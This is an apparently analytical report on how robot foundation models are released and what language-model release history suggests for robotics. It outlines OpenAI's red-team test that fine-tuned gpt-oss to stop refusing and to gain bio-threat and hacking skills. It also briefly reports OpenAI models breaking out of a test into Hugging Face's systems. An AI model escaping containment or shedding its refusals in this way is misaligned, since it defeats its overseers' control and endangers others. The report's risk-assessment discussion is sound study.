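Suppose a worker costs $5 an hour and a robot works at half the worker's speed. Each hour of the robot's time replaces $2.50 of labour. A $1 hourly fee for the hosted model would take 40% of that saving, before the customer pays for the robot, electricity or repairs. If the worker costs $25 an hour, the same fee would take 8%.

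Many factories, shops and government bodies also won't let their data leave the premises. They would want the developer to install the model on their own computers or in a part of the cloud that only they use.

Finally, 钛媒体 asks who is responsible when the robot fails. Chinese customers often pay for a finished project after an acceptance test. If the developer provides only logs and evaluations, and won't help fix the installation or pay for damage, its responsibility is hard to write into a contract. This is a fair objection to hosted models, but downloading a model doesn't solve the problem. The Apache 2.0 licence on Praxis-1 excludes warranties and nearly all liability, so a factory that downloads it has even less claim on the developer.

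A researcher who develops robot algorithms was more hopeful. He wanted to train Physical Intelligence's model and his own on the same data to see how much they differed. Any robot maker with access to the models could run that comparison on its own robots. Developers who have relied on carefully chosen videos may find such comparisons uncomfortable, but everyone else would learn from them.

### Other hosted services

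Li (2026), in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, describes two companies besides Physical Intelligence that sell this kind of access. One of them, Dream Labs in San Francisco, opened its service in October 2026 and charges by how long the robot works. It advertises a model that can control unfamiliar robots without fine-tuning, mainly robots with two arms and simple grippers. In the company's own simulated tests, fine-tuning made most, but not all, of the robots better at following instructions.

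Dexmal, a Chinese company, launched its service in July and expanded it in November. The service gives customers training software and a guide to collecting data. For example, if a robot can do the basic task but keeps going wrong at one point, a person can take over at that point, record the correction and use it for training.

Li's article is very favourable to Dexmal and repeats its figures of more than 1,200 parcels an hour with a success rate above 99%. Dexmal reported those results itself, after adapting the model to that job. The model it now offers, DM0.5, is apparently the successor to DM0, which failed all 180 of its real-robot trials in RoboDojo. Customers should test DM0.5 on their own work before relying on either result.

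Li also points out that plenty of open robot models exist, but users still have to know how to prepare data, organize the training and learn from failures. Li guesses that only about a thousand people in China can really use the tools for this. Nobody has counted them, but if the guess is close, most of the companies that might want to experiment can't make use of free weights.

### NVIDIA, Google and Runway

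NVIDIA released Cosmos 3, the model that IF1001 later used in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in versions with 16 billion and 64 billion parameters. It also published six synthetic datasets out of the 393 used in training, so outsiders can adapt the model but would struggle to repeat the whole training run. GR00T, NVIDIA's VLA, also has public weights, but it is a separate release that the Cosmos licence doesn't automatically cover. A company would need to check the terms of the version it plans to use.

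Google has been more selective. It has limited Gemini Robotics, its VLA, to chosen testers, but offers the related Gemini Robotics-ER (embodied reasoning) models more widely through hosted access. The ER models can find objects in a camera image and plan the steps of a task, but other software has to produce the movements. Labs can use them for experiments on planning, but will learn little about how well Google's VLA handles a towel.

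Sacra's *Open Weights Drive Robot Adoption* contrasts Physical Intelligence's "open-source approach" with the partnerships of Google DeepMind, which developed Gemini Robotics. It argues that closed ecosystems limit how many outsiders adopt a model. The contrast was clear in 2025 but is much weaker now, because Physical Intelligence's newest models cannot be downloaded either.

Wheatley (2026), in *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots*, reports that Google did open parts of Intrinsic's industrial software on 22 September 2026, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The stated aim was to save developers from rebuilding the same basic software for every new robot.

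The package, Intrinsic Core, includes software for controlling arms, planning paths that avoid collisions, calibrating cameras and simulating a robot's work, according to *An open source approach to physical AI from Intrinsic* (Smith, 2026). It isn't a robot foundation model. Google has shared some of the tools that a policy needs but kept the policy itself. A lab could use these tools with somebody else's policy. Camera calibration, for instance, could help with the bumped camera that sends a gripper to the wrong place.

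Runway released Praxis-1 in two stages. In September 2026 it gave the model to three robot makers for testing, which Runway said was meant to check how well the model worked and whether it was safe. On 11 November it published the weights. This order makes sense because a developer can still fix problems before the weights are public. However, neither announcement includes the safety test results, so other developers can't learn from them.

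Ultra, one of the three robot makers, had also tested Physical Intelligence's models. It could compare the two developers' models on the same warehouse job, which would be more useful than either developer's account of its own model.

### Chinese releases

Chinese companies have published many robot models, some trained on a lot of data. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of real recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot (*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*). They published the code, base model and benchmark data "to advance the field of robot learning".

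Xiaomi used much more data. It pretrained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on more than 100,000 hours of UMI data, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). People collect UMI data by doing tasks with a handheld gripper with a camera attached, so no robot is needed. Xiaomi then used over 10,000 hours of data from various robots. TechNode's description of the release covers fine-tuning, deployment and benchmark tests but not the training data, so the release is open-weights in the strict sense.

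Several others came out around the same time as Cosmos 3, all with open weights:

- Alibaba's Qwen-VLA.
- τ0-WM, from the robot maker AGIBOT, a world action model with 5 billion parameters. It trained on 27,300 hours of data, about two-thirds of it from people teleoperating two-armed robots.
- Wall-OSS-0.5, from X Square, a VLA with 4 billion parameters. X Square reports that it can handle objects without fine-tuning for the task, which other labs can check by downloading it.

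These releases make the field less dependent on any one company. LingBot-VLA and τ0-WM were each trained on more robot data than π0's 10,000 hours, so a lab that wants a well-trained starting point has more than one option. But more data hasn't always made a better model. In RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, the second version of LingBot-VLA did much worse than the older π0.5 on all three kinds of arm. If Physical Intelligence hadn't released π0.5, labs could have used other models, but those might not have been as good.

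### Developers that publish no weights

Figure, Skild AI and Generalist have not published weights for their robot foundation models, nor has Tesla for its Optimus humanoid or Google for Gemini Robotics. Physical Intelligence's recent models are also closed. Outsiders therefore cannot study the internals of models from many of the best-funded efforts in the United States.

Some of these developers publish papers that give outsiders a fair amount to work with. Physical Intelligence described a training method called Recap, which it used for π\*0.6. In outline, a second network estimates how well the task is going at each moment. The program then labels each movement by whether things went better or worse than expected, and the policy learns which kind to produce.

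*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, rebuilt Recap to compare it with a new method. The researchers trained a separate estimating network for each task, whereas the original used one for many tasks. They labelled the best 30% of moments as positive, and replaced the original's written labels with special symbols. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the study tested a modified version of Recap, and the original might have done well even if this version did badly.

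According to Li, Dexmal offers training with Recap to its own customers. So a competitor can benefit from a published method without having the weights.

*OpenPIE-0.6* is an attempt to supply a complete substitute for Physical Intelligence's π0.6, with downloadable weights and training code. Labs can use it to try a similar architecture, but either model may have faults that the other doesn't.

### What can an outside lab do with each form of access?

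The releases above fall roughly into four forms of access, and the table shows what each usually allows. Access for selected testers varies a lot because it depends on each tester's agreement with the developer.

| Can the lab… | Selected testing | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloadable weights | Full open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model on its own robot? | Yes, if chosen | Yes, if admitted | Yes | Yes |
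| Fine-tune it? | Sometimes | Yes, with the options on offer | Yes | Yes |
| Change the architecture? | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Look inside the network? | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run it without the internet? | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep its recordings to itself? | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run the same version in two years? | Sometimes | Only if the developer keeps it available | Yes | Yes |
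| Repeat the original training? | No | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Very few releases belong in the last column. SmolVLA comes close, and *A1* (2026) describes its VLA as fully transparent and open source in its title. Such models are very important to anyone who wants to study the training data, but most large developers release only the weights.

#### Finding out what a model can do

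All four forms of release let outsiders do some testing, so each partly meets the need for outside experiments that arises because developers can't predict what their models will do. The number and variety of testers may matter more than whether they have the weights.

Selected testing can cover a surprisingly wide variety of robots and tasks. The companies that worked with Physical Intelligence used robots for earth-moving, cooking, packing and laundry, whereas all seven universities in RoboArena used the same type of arm. The weakness is that the developer chooses the testers and often publishes their results. A lab that expects to find serious faults may not be invited, and a partner that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism.

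Hosted fine-tuning can reach many more people. It suits robot makers that understand their hardware and customers but have nobody who can run a training program. If Li is even roughly right about how few people have these skills, a cheap hosted service could lead to more experiments than a free download. Most would be attempts to use the model for new jobs, and the developer would hear about more of them than the public would.

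#### Trying different methods

For many groups to try different methods, they must be able to change a model as well as test it. The winners of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, for example, had to alter π0.5. Customers of a hosted service could make such changes only if the developer had thought to offer them, and the most interesting ideas are often ones the developer hasn't thought of.

Downloadable weights allow this kind of work, but not experiments on pretraining. A lab would need full open source and a large computing budget to find out whether π0.5 would have been better with half as much laundry data. A developer with secret data could still run the experiment for outsiders and publish the result, though none of the developers above seems to offer this.

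#### Getting ready for better models

Robot makers can gain useful experience under any of these arrangements, including a hosted service. They can also keep copies of their recordings and use them with another model later.

A common file format makes it easier to switch between models. openpi trains on data in the format of LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software, and Dexmal's service accepts it too. Praxis-1 also works with LeRobot. A company can therefore try several models without recording its data again, and can change suppliers if prices rise. It would still have to fine-tune and test the new model.

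#### Checking results later

Researchers also need to be able to repeat each other's experiments, and the quick updates that Physical Intelligence presents as an advantage of its service can ruin their comparisons. Most customers, though, will be glad to get a better model without doing anything.

Suppose a lab finds that a hosted model folds 60% of towels in October. In January the lab adds a new camera and the figure rises to 80%. If the developer also updated the model in December, the lab can't tell how much the camera helped. To find out, it would have to run the old set-up again on the new model, and nobody could repeat the October test. Fixed version numbers would let the lab measure the camera's effect, provided that the developer didn't withdraw the old versions. Downloaded weights would let the lab measure that effect and let others repeat the October test.

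#### Older models open, newer models hosted

Physical Intelligence combines open release with hosted access. Researchers can examine the internals of π0.5, and companies that want the best performance can apply for the hosted service. This allows broader experimentation than hosted access alone would, and it protects the company's newest work.

Combining an open older model with hosted access to a newer one becomes less useful as the two models differ more. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on instructions that can include, besides the written task, how fast and how well to do the job and a generated picture of what the scene should look like after the next step. If a lab finds that π0.5 ignores part of an instruction, π0.7 may have the same fault, a different one or none. Someone with hosted access could check whether π0.7 made the same mistake but couldn't look inside the model to find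 out why.

A developer could narrow this gap without releasing its best model. It could publish each model's weights when a better one replaces it in the hosted service, if it judged the old one safe to release. Researchers would then be only one generation behind, and anyone who had tested the old version through the service could repeat the test.

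## How have language-model developers handled release, and what carries over to robots?

When Physical Intelligence released π0, it hoped outsiders would do as much with it as they had with open language models. Developers of language models have been arguing about release since 2019, and several have changed their minds, some more than once. Robotics developers can learn from what followed each decision, though differences between robots and chatbots limit the comparison.

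### GPT-2: release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released two mid-sized versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

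OpenAI used those nine months to look for possible harms. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

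That is hard to interpret. The slow release may have discouraged misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

OpenAI also had less control over access to a model like GPT-2 than it seemed to. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own model the same size as the full GPT-2, which cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so they recreated it by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done. Their model had been available for more than two months when OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

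OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it offered hosted access instead, which it said would help pay for research, spare users from running a very large model, and let the company cut off anyone who misused the model. Physical Intelligence did much the same with robots six years later.

### LLaMA: a leak after one week

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. To prevent misuse, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

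Outsiders got to work very quickly. Within days of the leak, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. In mid-March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of that model that could follow instructions. The team fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models, and the whole project cost less than $600. (The Stanford researchers had proper access to LLaMA, so they would probably have built Alpaca without the leak.)

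In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask why it hadn't foreseen the leak, and warned of fraud, malware and harassment. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse the leaked copies caused.

A robotics company that shares weights with selected testers runs the same risk, because one careless or disgruntled tester can make the weights public. A developer that couldn't accept that outcome would be safer giving testers hosted access.

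### Meta's later models

In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download. The licence allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Meta called the model open source, although it kept the training data private. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, describes the largest version as the first open model to approach the best closed ones.

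A year later Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, argued that Meta could afford to give it away because selling access to models wasn't its business. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

Meta now releases small models and is less forthcoming about large ones. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). It promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 by other means. According to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, 2026), Meta planned to launch more open-weight models soon. But when it released Muse Spark 1.3 three weeks later, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin,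 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its MIT licence allows almost any use. The alarm came mostly after the release, from people outside the company. Investors worried that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips, and NVIDIA's share price fell 17% in one day. American officials worried that the United States was losing its lead.

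DeepSeek also published a paper on its method. The model tried many problems in mathematics and programming, software checked the answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. Within days, Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. Other groups soon got the method to work on much smaller models.

R1 seems to have mattered more to researchers than to businesses at first. SemiAnalysis says R1 got little economic use, unlike the open models of summer 2026.

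It also put pressure on OpenAI. Within two weeks of the release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

### gpt-oss and the malicious fine-tuner

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025, in two sizes and under the Apache 2.0 licence. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests because, he wrote, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

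Companies usually test the model they are about to release. OpenAI also tested what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*:

1. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them, with access to a web browser.
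3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in which a player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with the best open models from other developers.

The maliciously trained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its own threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. They were slightly better at biology than other open models, but not enough to change much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

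The comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is an estimate of marginal risk and is more useful than the comparison with o3. OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and close their accounts, but nobody monitors private copies of gpt-oss, so gpt-oss could still be more dangerous even if it is the weaker model. OpenAI also ran the test itself, covered only two kinds of harm, and used 2025 training methods. People who fine-tune gpt-oss in 2028 will have better methods.

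Even so, OpenAI's 2025 test was much better than the one it had for GPT-2. The company tried to produce a dangerous version of the model itself before anyone else could, whereas in 2019 it had mainly watched for misuse by other people.

### How far behind are open models now?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index that combines several benchmarks.

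| Open model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

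Llama 3.1 trailed closed models by about as much in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in 2026, and the lag varied a lot in between, so the figures don't show open models steadily catching up. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This suggests that some open models score higher on public tests partly because their training resembled those tests.

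Not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The robot model π0 is roughly 850 times smaller and fits on a gaming graphics card. For now, open robot models are much easier to run than the best open language models.

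Moonshot also reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks before publishing the weights (Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). How long the reduction lasts depends on how easily somebody can train the ability back in. OpenAI's method would be a good way to test how easy that is.

### The dispute of summer 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models set off a public argument. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". OpenAI had signed by the end of the day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signers. Google signed over the weekend, and Microsoft later counted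 more than 270 signers.

The signers argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition will lower prices. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signers concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say closed models can also fail or leak, in ways outsiders can't detect. They also say that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'.

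An incident that month gave some support to the point about defenders. OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Closed commercial models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack records, so it used open models on its own computers (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)).

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* doesn't discuss robots, although some companies with robot models signed it. Of these, NVIDIA and Runway publish their robot models. Google keeps Gemini Robotics closed, so a signature is evidently little guide to what a company will do with its own weights. Physical Intelligence, Figure, Skild AI and Generalist aren't on the longer list of signers in a later copy, though they may have had no objection to the letter.

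The letter's signers ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. This proposal drew little attention, but it may be the letter's most useful one for robotics, because robotics labs have fewer of all three than language-model developers do.

#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never advocated banning open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it published the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that he favoured controls on chip exports, action against companies that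 copy closed models, and mandatory safety testing.

So the two sides disagreed less about a ban than the headlines suggested. It is harder to agree on who should decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and what happens if it does.

#### Landay: weights aren't enough

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the letter didn't go far enough. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he says that people who download weights still can't see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. He calls this kind of release "open distribution" rather than an open model.

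Landay wants developers to release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least a record of the data that outsiders can audit. Without these, researchers can't, for example, trace how training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. He also points out that the most important designs in modern AI came from published research that other labs could examine and improve.

His argument applies at least as well to robots. The public DROID recordings helped explain the marker pens in the Pennsylvania kitchen, but outsiders couldn't trace a behavior that came from Physical Intelligence's private recordings.

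Landay believes universities should build such models, since they can work on longer timescales than companies. This would be expensive, and he doesn't say who would pay.

#### Artzi: everyone has an interest

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, argues that people on all sides of the debate over open models are mostly defending their own interests. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. NVIDIA gains if many companies train models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Academics, including Artzi, depend on open models for their research.

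Landay is open to the same suspicion, because he proposes that institutions like his own should do the work. But someone with a stake in a proposal can still be right about it. Artzi mainly objects that the slogans hide two difficult problems.

Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model requires expensive hardware and electricity. If developers train open models on the outputs of closed ones, the developers of the closed models are partly paying for competing models.

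The other is China, where Artzi suspects that the government supports open-model companies as part of an industrial policy, though he stresses that nobody outside can tell how much. If he is right, Chinese companies could keep releasing strong models even when it makes little commercial sense, and American companies would find it hard to justify high prices for closed ones.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

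Much of the argument concerns *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. The White House has accused Moonshot of stealing from American companies in this way, and Anthropic has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Signers of the July letter defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept that some copying is unlawful. Chan reports that Zuckerberg went further in August, defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

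Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open models or put their developers on its main trade blacklist. The government had turned to narrower measures, including limits on what public bodies may buy. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to copy, partly by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

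In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Chinese developers also face pressure over distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says they have long relied on both tactics. If they fall behind, there could be fewer strong open language models, because the best American one already trails theirs by about three months.

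Robotics also depends on Chinese releases, such as LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The chip rule will probably affect these less than it affects Chinese language models, because robot models are much smaller. Their developers also need robot recordings, which they can make in China.

### What carries over to robots?

The strongest parallel between language models and robot models is that an open release gives many labs a shared starting point. Alpaca's team turned LLaMA into a useful assistant for under $600, and three researchers with about $13,000 turned π0.5 into the winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, though neither team could have paid for the original training.

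Open models also give researchers a common point of comparison. For years, language researchers compared new methods on GPT-2 and then on Llama, because anyone could run them. π0.5 now serves this purpose in robotics and appears in RoboColosseum, RoboDojo and RoboLab. However, comparison with an old model can make new ones look better than they are.

Developers in both fields have also become less open as their models became more valuable. OpenAI did so in 2020, Meta more recently, and Physical Intelligence after π0.5. The history of language models suggests that this can partly reverse. OpenAI returned to open weights after DeepSeek showed how much attention an open model could attract, although gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best closed models. Physical Intelligence might do something similar if Runway or a Chinese company drew away its users.

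A field can stay open even when its leading developers stop publishing their best work. When one language-model developer did so, another that was behind usually had a reason to publish. NVIDIA, Runway and Xiaomi may play that role in robotics. Raschka calculated how far open language models trailed closed ones, but nobody can do the same for robot models without public scores for the leading closed ones.

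Hosted access has had two weaknesses in language that robotics will probably share:

- It doesn't fully protect a model from copying. A customer could send camera images to a hosted robot model, save the movements it returns and train another model on them. The developer could forbid this in its contract, but might find it hard to detect.
- A government can cut it off. Stanford HAI reports that the Commerce Department once forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline under an export-control order. A factory whose robots relied on a hosted model could stop working for reasons that had nothing to do with the factory.

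### What doesn't carry over?

People can try a language model at almost no cost. In March 2023, someone with a laptop could download LLaMA, type a hundred questions in an evening and share the results. Casual users like this did much of the early work on LLaMA. Robot trials are much slower and more expensive, so a free robot model will attract far fewer casual experiments.

DeepSeek's training method works well for mathematics because a program can check thousands of answers without human help. But when a real robot is learning to fold towels, someone has to judge each result and crumple the towel again for the next attempt.

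Language models also work the same way almost everywhere, but robot users have to deal with different arms, grippers and cameras. This is why Jayaraj doubts that robotics will have a moment like Llama's.

Robotics training data is also harder to replace, which makes open release *more* important than it is for language models. Gokaslan and Cohen could rebuild GPT-2's training data from the web, and Meta trained LLaMA entirely on public sources, but nobody can download a substitute for Physical Intelligence's private recordings. Researchers would have had a model similar to GPT-2 even if OpenAI had never released it, but outsiders may have to wait much longer for an equivalent robot model if the companies with the most data keep their weights private.

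This also means a robotics company gives up more than a language-model developer does by releasing its weights, and withholding them is more likely to keep similar models out of public hands. OpenAI delayed the public's access to models of GPT-2's size by about six months when it withheld GPT-2. A robotics company could expect a longer delay, at least until handheld grippers and video of people make robot data cheap to collect.

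Finally, robots and language models can cause different harms. One computer running a language model can write messages to a million people, which is roughly what OpenAI feared in 2019. A robot can physically harm only people or things near it, and each additional robot costs money. That limits how fast deliberate misuse could spread, unless an attacker takes over robots that other people have already installed. However, physical injuries are harder to undo than a fake article, which might be deleted.

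A developer of robot models could still adapt the gpt-oss test. Its engineers would fine-tune the model as well as they could on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, such as carrying a marked box past obstacles to a target, and compare its performance with that of older software and a hosted agent like GPT-6 Astra. No robotics developer seems to have published such a test. The first ones would probably find little to worry about, because current models control walking robots badly, but they would provide a baseline for later tests.
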